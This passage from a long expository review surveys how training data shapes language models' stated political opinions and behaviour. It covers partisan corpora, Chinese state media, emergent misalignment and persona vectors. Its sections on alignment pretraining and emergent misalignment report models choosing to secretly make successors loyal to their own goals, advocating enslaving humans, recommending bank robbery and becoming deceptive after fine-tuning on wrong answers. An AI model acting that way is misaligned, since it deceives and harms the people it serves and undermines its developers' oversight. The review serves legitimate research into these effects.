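The way the issues are defined also raises the correlations. Support is the left-wing position on four of them, such as environmental protection, and the right-wing position on the other four, such as restrictive migration policy. A corpus and a model that both lean left will therefore tend to have positive scores on the same four issues and negative scores on the rest. By the counts above, this split accounts for about 83% of the variation in RefinedWeb's scores, so a model with an equally strong split but no other resemblance to RefinedWeb would still correlate with it at about 0.83.

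The correlations therefore show mainly that the datasets and the models lean the same way. They are much weaker evidence that a model takes its position on each issue from its training data, and Ceron and colleagues don't claim that changing the data would change the model's views by a matching amount.

Ceron and colleagues also conclude that curation, the selection and filtering of text, has only a limited effect on a corpus's overall political orientation, though it can change how strongly the corpus leans. All four datasets lean in the same direction on every issue. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which they describe as the least curated, differ significantly from both Olmo 3 datasets on foreign policy and economic policy. No two of the four datasets differ significantly on law and order or on financial policy.

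This compares finished corpora that differ in source and date, not the same pages before and after filtering, so a filter could still have removed more text from one side than the other.

### Models and the Supreme Court

Xu and colleagues compared the opinions models state with those in training text and those of people. They took questions from a survey about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on issues such as abortion, gun control and voting rights, and put them to eight assistants, including GPT-4o and two versions of OLMo, an earlier model in the Olmo series. At least 1,500 people had answered each survey question.

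The researchers searched five training corpora for keywords such as "capital punishment" and the names of the parties. Llama 3 70B then rated each document from 1 to 5 for how far it supported the court's decision. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.68.

The two OLMo models' answers correlated with Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. They correlated significantly less with the answers of each human group (the general public, Democrats, Republicans and the justices). A shared left-wing lean is therefore a less likely explanation here than in Ceron and colleagues' study. If the OLMo models simply took the liberal side in each case, their answers should have matched those of Democrats fairly well.

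But most of the other models also correlated with Dolma and two similar corpora, whether or not they were known to have been trained on those corpora. One of these models was GPT-4o, whose training data is unknown. The corpora resemble one another, so its correlation may only mean that GPT-4o learned from similar text.

The method itself may also create some of the agreement. A language model rated the documents, and if its own leanings affected the ratings, those ratings would resemble the opinions of other language models. Ceron and colleagues' study has the same weakness. The human checks limit the problem but don't rule it out.

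Also, not all the documents argue for a position. For a case on handgun bans, the search found one that describes how gun sales rose after Barack Obama's election. Such reporting could also affect a model's answers, but a correlation based on it isn't specifically about arguments.

### Training on one side

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled experiment in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They further trained two models from 2019, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (which fills in missing words), on six text collections of similar size. For each leaning (left, right and centre), they built one collection from news sites and one from Reddit. They removed posts that a classifier labelled hateful.

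The researchers measured opinions with the political compass test, which uses 62 statements to give an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to 10. Higher social scores are more conservative. Training generally moved the models toward the political leaning of the text. The clearest case was RoBERTa, whose social score fell from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts.

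Most of the other shifts were small. For RoBERTa, Reddit text changed the social score by 1.60 points on average and news text by 0.64. Training on more text or for more rounds didn't push the model to either extreme.

The test was crude by later standards. When asked about the statement that mothers' first duty is to be homemakers, GPT-2 responded with a remark about women entrepreneurs and whom they would hire. Another model then judged whether such responses agreed with the statement. Feng and colleagues generated ten responses to each statement and discarded unclear ones, but unlike Ceron and colleagues, they didn't vary the wording.

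Partisan text also affected how RoBERTa judged other people's claims. After training on left-leaning text, it caught more false claims from right-leaning outlets and missed more from left-leaning ones. Training on right-leaning text had the opposite effect. A model's questionnaire answers may therefore reflect only part of what it learns from one-sided text.

Feng and colleagues varied the political leaning of the training text but didn't separately vary the quality of its arguments. Topic and tone also varied, since people on left-leaning and right-leaning forums discuss different things in different ways. If the arguments on one forum were more careful than those on another, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of that care from the effect of the forum's politics.

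### Training on stories about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and cleaner experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*, though not on politics. They tested whether a model behaves worse if its training text describes badly behaved AI. This is a special case of the question of whether training text shapes the views a model states, because the text takes a position on how an AI assistant will act.

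The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

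Each question in the test described a situation and offered two actions, one of them "misaligned," meaning that the AI would pursue its own goals against its developers' intentions. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers used eight versions of the prompt, with the answers in both orders.

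Some questions came from articles, and the artificial documents covered the same situations, with around 2,800 documents per question on each side. Other questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
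| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations the documents didn't cover. Removing most discussion of AI helped less. Documents about badly behaved AI made results slightly worse on the article questions but not on the others.

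The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training, first on example answers, then on preferred and rejected ones. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples chose it 9% of the time. Post-training had narrowed the gap between them from 36 points to 25. Oddly, the model trained on bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behavior in pretraining may make it easier to correct later, much as toxic text did in the experiment with 4chan posts.

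The documents also worked when the researchers added them late in training. In one comparison after post-training, a model that had seen them throughout training chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that had seen less than a tenth as many of these tokens, all in a short final stage. A modest amount of one-sided text may therefore have more effect if it is added near the end of training.

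The two artificial sets had similar formats, including news articles, research papers and fiction, so style probably doesn't explain the difference between them. The experiment varied position and amount, but not argument quality. The documents do contain some reasoning, because they explain why the AI rejected the other action.

That reasoning could be part of why the good examples worked so well. Tice and colleagues note that many of them describe an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, while the filtered training text contained few such decisions. In the terms used for argument quality, these documents answer an objection. To test whether the reasoning matters, researchers would need to train another model on documents in which the AI behaves well but no reasons are given.

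The models are small by current standards, and the researchers trained each version only once. The test also asks a model to pick an action from a list, and its choices may not predict what it would do with real tools.

### Scripted and unscripted news

Political text can reach a corpus in large amounts because someone organizes its distribution. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected with nearly 200 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus.

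About 3.1 million of these documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the state material, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that blocked those sites would miss most of the copied text.

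Commercial models appear to have trained on this material too. When the researchers gave them the first half of typical 20-word phrases from state media, the models completed about 3% to 10% of the phrases almost exactly. Messing, one of the researchers, later reported that newer models complete such phrases substantially more often.

To test the effect on opinions, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B further training on three sets of Chinese text:

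- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, with similar topics, dates and lengths
- ordinary web documents of similar length, with the state material removed

Every version then received the same post-training in English. The researchers asked each version, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of a model that had received only the post-training, and judged which was more favorable to the Chinese government. If the earlier training had no effect, GPT-4o would pick each version's answer half the time.

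After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the model was more favorable almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also raised the figure, but by less. For example, when asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on ordinary web documents said yes. The one trained on unscripted news said no but called the political system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

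The scripted and unscripted news articles were roughly similar in subject, period and length, so something else about the scripted articles probably made them more influential. They may have been more favorable to the government, or they may have repeated the same claims in more similar words. Waight and colleagues think consistent phrasing makes such material easier for a model to learn, which would fit how repeated errors influenced models in Krestnikov's experiments. But nobody rated the articles' reasoning, and a scripted news report may contain no argument.

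The 80% figure also measures how often answers changed, not how much they changed. The articles came at the very end of training, so they probably had more influence than they would have had in the middle of a large pretraining corpus.

The researchers looked for the same effect in commercial models by asking questions in two languages. In 75% of cases, people judged GPT-3.5's answers about China to be more favorable when the question was in Chinese, compared with 53%, close to chance, for questions that weren't about China. Across 37 other countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, the less free the press was, the more models tended to favor the government when answering in the local language. These comparisons can't separate the effect of scripted news from that of everything else people write in each language.

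### Do the opinions come from post-training?

Developers choose the examples and preferences used in post-training, so a model's opinions might come mostly from those choices. Developers can change what a model says about politics. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered the chatbot toward a particular political topic.

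Government rules are another reason developers deliberately change the opinions a model states. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, answered 99% of their questions more favorably to China than GPT-4o did. Training text and the regulations could each explain some of that gap.

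Comparing models from different countries can't settle how argumentative text shapes the opinions they state. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a model's region of origin affects its training text, the languages it supports and its moderation policies all at once.

Ceron and colleagues take the Olmo 3 results as a sign that pretraining establishes most of the resemblance between the model's stated opinions and its training data. The base model leaned in the same direction as the later versions on all eight policy issues, and its correlation with the mid-training data was 0.91. After training on example answers, the model's correlation with those examples was only slightly higher, at 0.96.

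But Olmo 3's pretraining and post-training data lean the same way on every issue, so a model whose opinions match one dataset may have learned them from the other. The example answers in the post-training data also leaned more strongly than the pretraining text on five of the eight issues. Most of the assistants' scores were further from zero than the base model's. The assistants may have learned a stronger lean from the example answers, or they may have become better at answering the question.

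Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the OLMo models' opinions and the post-training data. That is weak evidence against an effect, because they found relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in one post-training dataset and 10 in the other. Post-training could also change opinions without containing any political text, for example by rewarding a cautious or agreeable tone.

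The controlled experiments are more informative. Tice and colleagues gave identical post-training to models with different pretraining text, and the models still behaved differently. Waight and colleagues got a similar result with continual pretraining. So post-training can't be the only source of a model's stated views, at least when it is fairly light, as it was in these experiments. Neither study used the long reinforcement learning that major developers now use.

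These experiments didn't vary the post-training, so they also don't show that pretraining matters more than post-training. Researchers could compare the two stages with the design that Itzhak and colleagues used for cognitive biases. They could train one base model on mostly left-leaning text and another on mostly right-leaning text, then give one copy of each the same left-leaning post-training and another copy the same right-leaning post-training. If the four assistants' opinions followed the pretraining text, the post-training would have had little effect, and if they followed the post-training text, the pretraining would have had little effect. The result would depend on the amount of text at each stage, so a single experiment wouldn't give a general answer.

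### More arguments or better arguments?

Suppose most letters about speed limits in a model's training data favor lower limits, and the model does too. It may have learned this opinion from the number of letters or from the strength of their arguments. The two are hard to separate in web text, because good arguments may attract more writers to a position, but so may a bad argument that is catchy.

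An experiment could separate them by training four copies of a model on letters about one policy:

| | Supporting letters are sound | Supporting letters are fallacious |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers for and against | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| Three letters for, one against | Model 3 | Model 4 |

The opposing letters would be equally good in all four sets, and the total amount of text would stay the same. Comparing model 1 with model 2 would then show the effect of better arguments, and comparing it with model 3 would show the effect of more arguments. If model 4 supported the policy more strongly than model 1, a majority of bad arguments would have influenced the model more than an equal share of good ones.

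If the model learned only how often each position appears, the quality of the letters would make no difference. The formula for documents would give a corpus score of zero for equal numbers of supporting and opposing letters, and (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5 for three supporting letters to each opposing one.

The sound and fallacious letters would have to match in length, polish and, as far as possible, facts, which letters (a) and (c) don't. In a better pair, both letters would include the braking distances and the incident on Mill Lane, but the sound one would base its conclusion on the braking distances and the fallacious one on the single inattentive driver. Several people would need to rate the letters' cogency, because annotators often disagree about it.

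Repeating the experiment with the sides swapped would also help, because any opinion the model already had would cancel out. All four models should get the same post-training, and researchers should measure their views over many wordings of the question. They should also examine the reasons the models give, since fallacious letters might change the reasons without changing the position.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. *MillStone* (2025) presents models with arguments on contentious issues, either in equal numbers for each side or with three on one side and one on the other. The arguments are human-written, but they appear in the prompt, where a model can process both sides together before it answers. In training, a model usually learns to predict each argument without the opposing one in view, so an effect of the number of arguments in a prompt might not carry over.

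Of the training studies here, the comparison of scripted and unscripted Chinese news comes closest to varying the kind of text while keeping the subject the same. A version for arguments would compare a set of sound articles with a set of fallacious ones that support the same conclusion equally firmly.

The number of letters would probably matter more than their quality, because next-token training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training data. Sound arguments could still have some advantage if other text in the corpus supports their premises. Physics textbooks support what letter (a) says about braking distances, while very little text would support the claim that one driver on Mill Lane represents a whole city.

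## How training on wrong answers changes behaviour on other subjects

A model trained on one-sided political text tends to lean the same way. More surprisingly, training a model on wrong advice about car maintenance can lead it to recommend robbing a bank. If training on errors in one subject can change a model's behaviour in others, a model trained on bad arguments might learn more from them than their conclusions.

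### From insecure code to bank robbery

Betley and colleagues discovered this kind of spread in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving it a short round of post-training on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. When they asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes advocated enslaving humans or gave malicious advice. They called the effect emergent misalignment. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Betley was running an unrelated experiment when he happened to ask the model about its own alignment.

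In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested training on eight other subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, math and science. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer, then tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

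Training on wrong answers caused misalignment whichever subject they covered, while training on correct answers caused none. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones, such as advice never to see a doctor. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical replies, which counted as incoherent rather than misaligned. Still, subtly wrong answers with plenty of technical detail resemble polished fallacies more than obviously wrong answers do.

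*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only two of 12 open models, and stopping the training earlier usually avoided it with little loss of performance on the task the model was learning. The effect can also depend on superficial features of the data. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, further training on just 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of the misalignment. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that this kind of rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length.

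### How persona vectors measure a trait

Counting bad answers shows that a model has changed. To measure what has changed inside it, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in the space of these numbers that corresponds to a trait. They found such directions for evil, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right).

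To find the direction for evil, researchers write pairs of contrasting prompts, one that tells the model to be evil and one that tells it to be harmless. The model then answers the same questions under both. One question in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* asks what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash, and the evil answer is to keep the money and return the wallet empty. A second model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait. The researchers then average the activations over the remaining answers of each kind and subtract:

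v = h₊ − h₋

Here h₊ is the average for the evil answers, h₋ is the average for the harmless ones, and v is the persona vector. To measure how far some other text lies in that direction, they run it through the model, average its activations to get h, and calculate the projection:

(h · v) / ‖v‖

Suppose a model had only two activations, with averages of (4, 5) for evil answers and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The persona vector would be the difference, (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A training set with an average of (3, 2) would have a projection of (3×3 + 2×4) / 5 = 3.4. If a matching set of correct answers had an average of (2, 1), its projection would be 2, so the first set would lie 1.4 further in the direction of evil. Real models have thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same.

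Researchers can apply this to a training set before using it, or to a model's answers before and after fine-tuning. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues used the second approach and found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how much of the corresponding trait the model then showed. Chen and colleagues also created training sets with two levels of mistakes, and found that training on math problems with invalid solutions made a model more evil.

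An invalid solution is bad reasoning, so that result comes fairly close to a test of bad argument. But invalid solutions often lead to wrong answers, and those answers, rather than the bad reasoning, could have caused the change.

### Five levels of wrongness

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues extended the two levels to five and used subjects with no obvious connection to harm: math, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They had a model write wrong answers and then rewrite them three times, making them more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini scored the wrongness of every answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. These examples come from a small model in the study, Qwen2.5-7B:

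| Level | Where to see the Eiffel Tower | A word problem whose answer is 108 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Madrid | 110, with a slip in the last calculation |
| 3 | London | 324, after misreading one of the quantities |
| 5 | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico | 240, after steps that contradict the problem and each other |

The main experiment used a larger open model, Qwen3.6-27B. The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after fine-tuning on the mildest math errors, and to over 60% after fine-tuning on the worst. In all four subjects, the less the model had believed the wrong answers before training on them, the more misaligned it became, with correlations above 0.8 on Betley and colleagues' questions. The model kept most of its general knowledge, so a loss of ability doesn't explain the change.

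This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that subtle errors did slightly more damage. However, the two studies used different questions and scoring. The wrong answers in Wang and colleagues' study were also often harmful advice, which could cause misalignment whether or not the error is obvious.

The researchers also projected the model's answers to 50 neutral questions onto eight persona vectors. Dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) increased the most, and increased further as the training answers became more wrong. Overconfidence here means that the model's activations resemble those of overconfident writing, and isn't a measure of calibration. The traits changed more regularly than the personality scores that Xing and colleagues found after training on social media posts.

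In math, solutions at the higher levels contain more faulty steps, so the reasoning gets worse along with the answer. But the trivia answers are single sentences with no reasoning, and training on them had a similar effect. Wrong conclusions alone therefore seem to be enough to cause the effect, and the experiment can't show whether bad reasoning does additional harm. It also has no examples like letter (c), where the reasoning is bad but the conclusion may well be right.

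### One false fact, taught in two ways

Developers update models with new facts that contradict what the models learned earlier. To imitate this, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 facts in which the model had high confidence, such as the result of the UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and changed them one at a time.

For each fact, they had a model answer 120 questions as if the opposite were true. In the referendum example, Remain had won by 52% to 48%. They collected two sets of answers with different instructions:

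- In the asserted version, the instructions told the model to base its answers on the false claim and never admit that it was false.
- In the story version, they described a world in which the claim was true, including what happened as a result, and told the model that it knew this to be so.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the questions and answers without the instructions. It learned to state the false facts from either version, but the story version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12.

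To find out why, they used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true. They calculated how much belief in the true fact had survived the training:

surviving belief = (T − F) / s

T and F are the probe's average scores for statements of the true fact and the false one, and s is the standard deviation of its scores on unrelated text. A value of zero means that the model represents the two facts as equally true. After training on the story version, most models had values below zero, so the false fact had largely replaced the true one.

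The more a model still believed the true fact after training, the more misaligned it was. The correlation was 0.96 for the asserted version and 0.80 for the story version, excluding a fact about Pluto that caused more misalignment than its belief score predicted.

### Why errors might spread

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the damage comes from training a model to state what it still represents as false. This is close to training it to lie, and a tendency to lie could easily affect its answers on other subjects. They also cite the models trained on math and trivia, which gave wrong answers in their own words but still assigned higher probabilities to the right answers in multiple-choice tests.

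The evidence for this cause is suggestive but mostly correlational. The asserted and story versions differ in wording as well as in how strongly the model comes to believe them. The asserted answers also resembled sycophantic text more closely, perhaps because of the instructions used to write them. At the same level of surviving belief, the story version still caused less misalignment, so belief can't be the whole explanation.

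Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation, similar to Joshi and colleagues' persona account of truthfulness. They think fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the characters the model learned in pretraining who would give such answers, along with everything else the model associates with them. They compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after fine-tuning and found one linked to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Boosting this feature made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other influential features were linked to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

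The two explanations are compatible. Someone who says the Eiffel Tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico is probably joking or lying, while someone who places it in Madrid may just be mistaken. A model could have learned that difference from its pretraining data.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that a model simply adopts an evil persona. They measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The further away a question was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. They found no consistent pattern of this kind when they instead told the original models to act evil. Changing the format of the training data from advice to code, or from code to advice, while keeping the content the same reduced misalignment by about half on average.

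These accounts predict different things about bad arguments:

- If the harm comes from stating what the model represents as false, letter (c) may do little. The model has no reason to doubt the incident on Mill Lane or to think that the speed limit should stay at 50, although it might represent the step from one driver to all drivers as unsound.
- If the harm depends on personas, it would matter whether careless arguers resemble dishonest people elsewhere in the corpus.
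- If the harm depends on closeness, training on the letter should mainly affect other questions that call for an opinion.

Training a model on one opinion can also change its other opinions, even when the training data contains nothing false. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to like sports teams from either the American South or the coasts. Their political opinions changed on many questions, but neither model became clearly more liberal or conservative. A preference for a team isn't an argument, but the result suggests that training on even harmless opinions can have side effects that are hard to predict.

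### When the traits form

Fine-tuning could strengthen a malicious character only if the model had already learned one. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* tested this on 17 copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 saved at different points in pretraining. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character named Alex who intends to cause harm and had the model continue the text. They then added the resulting persona vector to the model's activations as it wrote to see whether it brought out the trait.

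The method worked after 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. The vector for evil had nearly its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humor barely worked even at the end. The traits may form earlier than these measurements show, because the method needs a model that can already write coherent text.

The directions changed during pretraining. Their cosine similarity to the vectors from the end of pretraining started at about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 unrelated ones. Vectors from early in pretraining could still bring out the traits in the finished assistant. Training on preferred and rejected answers did the most to weaken evil and sycophancy, but didn't erase them.

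The researchers studied two families of models and four traits, which didn't include careless reasoning. They didn't look at which documents produced the traits. One could try the same method with some prompts that ask for careful arguments and others that ask for fallacious ones, then check whether letters (a) and (c) lie in different directions.

### From fine-tuning to a pretraining corpus

In these fine-tuning experiments, most or all of the examples are wrong, they are written in the assistant's voice, and they come at the end of training. In a pretraining corpus, bad arguments come from many different writers and are mixed with better text, and the model sees them before it is trained as an assistant. Each of these differences could make bad arguments in pretraining less harmful than the wrong answers in these experiments.

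Mixing correct answers into the training data reduces misalignment to some extent. When Wang and colleagues did this, misalignment appeared at 25% wrong answers for health advice but not until 75% for insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on such mixtures can behave well on standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful examples.

Some models are much more sensitive to misaligned data than others. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), mixing just 1% misaligned examples into ordinary fine-tuning data lowered Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score by 25%, while Llama 3.1 8B became clearly more deceptive only at about 30%. It would be hard to choose a safe percentage from these results, even for fine-tuning.

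Text written by people has had weaker effects than text written by models. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on naturally incorrect math solutions and on insecure code from real projects. Some of the models gave misaligned answers, but these models had also become incoherent. After the researchers excluded models that were too incoherent, less than 1% of the answers were misaligned.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ranked a million web documents from a corpus used for Olmo 3 by how strongly they activated features that can cause misalignment. Many of the top documents were blogs and opinion posts on political or moral subjects, and others described fictional villains. Some features responded to irony, mockery or cynical criticism on almost any subject.

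They then fine-tuned three assistants on selections of these documents, presented as answers to suitable prompts. A model had cleaned up the text but kept its content and tone. Gemma 3 27B had the highest rate of misaligned answers, 4.6%, and 32% of its answers were incoherent. Training it on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents raised the misaligned rate to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Questions and answers based on random documents produced a misaligned rate of 4.0%.

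The subject matter contributed to the harm, but only when the text had a suitable form. Vetter and colleagues couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the model-written phrasing made the difference. One of their interpretations is that fine-tuning connects a character learned in pretraining to the assistant role. An opinion post would do little to make that connection because it is not an assistant's reply.

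This is modest evidence that angry or cynical opinion writing is less dangerous to train on than wrong answers from an assistant. But presenting documents as answers also confused the models, so the results may reflect an awkward way of fine-tuning more than the effects of pretraining. The ranking also depended on tone and character, and nobody rated whether the arguments were sound.

The explanation based on belief gives another reason to expect less harm in pretraining. A model at the start of pretraining has no beliefs for a document to contradict. If a talking point is common and little else in the corpus contradicts it, the model may come to represent it as true, as happened with the coherent stories. The model would then be wrong but not dishonest. Later in pretraining, a false claim could contradict something the model has already learned, but most documents don't train it to answer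 as itself. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested only one kind of fine-tuning, so applying their explanation to pretraining remains a guess.

Direct experiments on pretraining are rare. Tice and colleagues added documents about badly behaved AI to their pretraining corpus, and these had a much smaller effect than most of the fine-tuning data. Unlike ordinary bad arguments, those documents described how an AI acts.

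*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the pretraining mix in an artificial world of simple tasks, each with a normal and a "misaligned" version. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the misaligned version of one task. When that task was easy, the share of misaligned examples in pretraining had little effect on how far the misbehavior spread to other tasks. When it was harder, the spread depended more on whether the model had already learned from such examples. Bad text in a corpus could therefore do little harm by itself but make a model more vulnerable to later training. According to the paper, a natural-language version of the experiment would be prohibitively expensive at the scale needed for reliable statistics.

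Screening training data can't fully prevent misalignment, because data that causes it may contain nothing that looks harmful. Even when developers find the bad examples, deleting them may not be the best response. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. Deleting a quarter of the bad advice had little measurable effect. Replacing those examples with correct answers to the same questions reduced misalignment by about a third, while paraphrasing them but keeping the bad advice showed no clear benefit.

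A corrected version of letter (c) would keep the proposal but replace the story about one driver with better reasons. Writing one is harder than correcting medical advice, because someone has to decide what a good argument for the proposal would be.

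## Which viewpoints filters keep and remove

Correcting a bad argument takes judgment, so developers mostly score texts and use the scores to decide which to delete. Deleting an argument also removes one instance of the position it supports. If a filter removes texts on one side of an issue more often, it changes the balance of opinion in the corpus, even if the opinions themselves don't affect the scores.

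### How a filter blind to opinion shifts the mix

Suppose a pool of web text contains 150 texts in favor of a proposal (A) and 100 against it (B), a ratio of 1.5. The effect of a filter on this ratio depends only on the two pass rates:

ratio after = ratio before × (pass rate of A / pass rate of B)

In a dataset with 150 texts supporting a view and 100 opposing it, a filter that keeps 10% of the supporting texts and 8% of the opposing ones leaves 15 and 8. The ratio of supporting to opposing texts rises from 1.5 to 1.875. The supporting share rises from 60% to about 65%, and this increase is the viewpoint skew. Pass rates of 90% and 72% would have the same effect, because the supporting rate is still 1.25 times the opposing rate.

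Style alone can produce such a gap. Suppose the filter keeps 20% of formal texts and 5% of informal ones, regardless of which side they take. If 50 of the 150 supporting texts are formal, the filter keeps 10 of those and 5 of the 100 informal ones. If 20 of the 100 opposing texts are formal, it keeps 4 of those and 4 of the 80 informal ones. The totals are again 15 supporting texts and 8 opposing ones.

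All four speed-limit letters support a lower limit. If most supporters write to the council in the style of (a) and (c), while most opponents post on a drivers' forum in the style of (b) and (d), a filter that favors formal prose would remove more of the opponents' arguments, including some good ones.

Developers usually apply several filters in a row, and the effects multiply. If one side starts with 1.5 times as much text as the other, three filters that each favor it by a factor of 1.25 would raise that to 2.9 times. The effects can cancel out if the filters favor different sides.

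Stricter filters tend to produce larger skews. The table below assumes that both sides' scores follow bell curves of equal width and the average supporting text scores 0.2 standard deviations higher than the average opposing text.

| Opposing texts kept | Supporting texts kept | Ratio multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.9% | 1.16 |
| 10% | 14.0% | 1.40 |
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.67 |

Random sampling weighted by score has a milder effect. At the setting Wettig and colleagues preferred for QuRating, the same difference in scores would multiply the ratio by only about 1.11 if the sample is a small part of the pool.

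### Topic, length and tone

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) audited GPT-3's quality filter by rebuilding it from OpenAI's description and running it on 910,000 newspaper articles from 1,410 American high schools. The filter gives each article a probability of being high quality.

Among 10,000 opinion pieces, topic affected the score most. Compared with pieces about food, pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher, and pieces about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling a piece's length added about 9 points, and using a first- or second-person pronoun, such as "I" or "you," lowered the score by 5 points.

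A filter that prefers some topics mainly changes which debates a model learns about. It can also favor one side of a debate, because people who disagree often talk about different things. Supporters of a lower speed limit might cite national road policy, while opponents describe their own drive to work. The filter would then score the opponents' writing lower for both its topic and its use of the first person.

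Gururangan and colleagues also compared average scores for 968 schools. Larger schools and schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. For example, schools in areas with twice the home values scored about one percentage point higher. Together, these factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Newspapers from counties that leaned Democratic also tended to score higher. Differences in wealth, education and location may account for this simple correlation. If students in rural areas hold different views, the filter would remove more of those views whatever the explanation. But nobody labeled the positions the articles took, and a county's vote is a poor guide to a student's views on school issues such as the dress code.

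### Blocked words

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the word list that the makers of C4 used to exclude pages, and compared C4 with a version built without the list. The list, which includes "sex," was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions.

The list removed about 30 million documents. These were 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, so the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. Longer pages are more likely to be removed because they have more chances to contain a blocked word. If one word in 10,000 were on the list, scattered at random, a 300-word comment would pass 97% of the time and a 3,000-word discussion 74% of the time. Under GPT-3's filter, by contrast, length raised a text's score.

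Much of what the list removed wasn't pornographic. Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 excluded documents by vocabulary, and only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Some of the excluded pages discussed laws on same-sex marriage.

A program trained on tweets from areas with different populations classified the documents by dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. The ratio of White-aligned to African American English documents therefore rose by a factor of about 1.6, which is the ratio of their pass rates (0.938 / 0.58).

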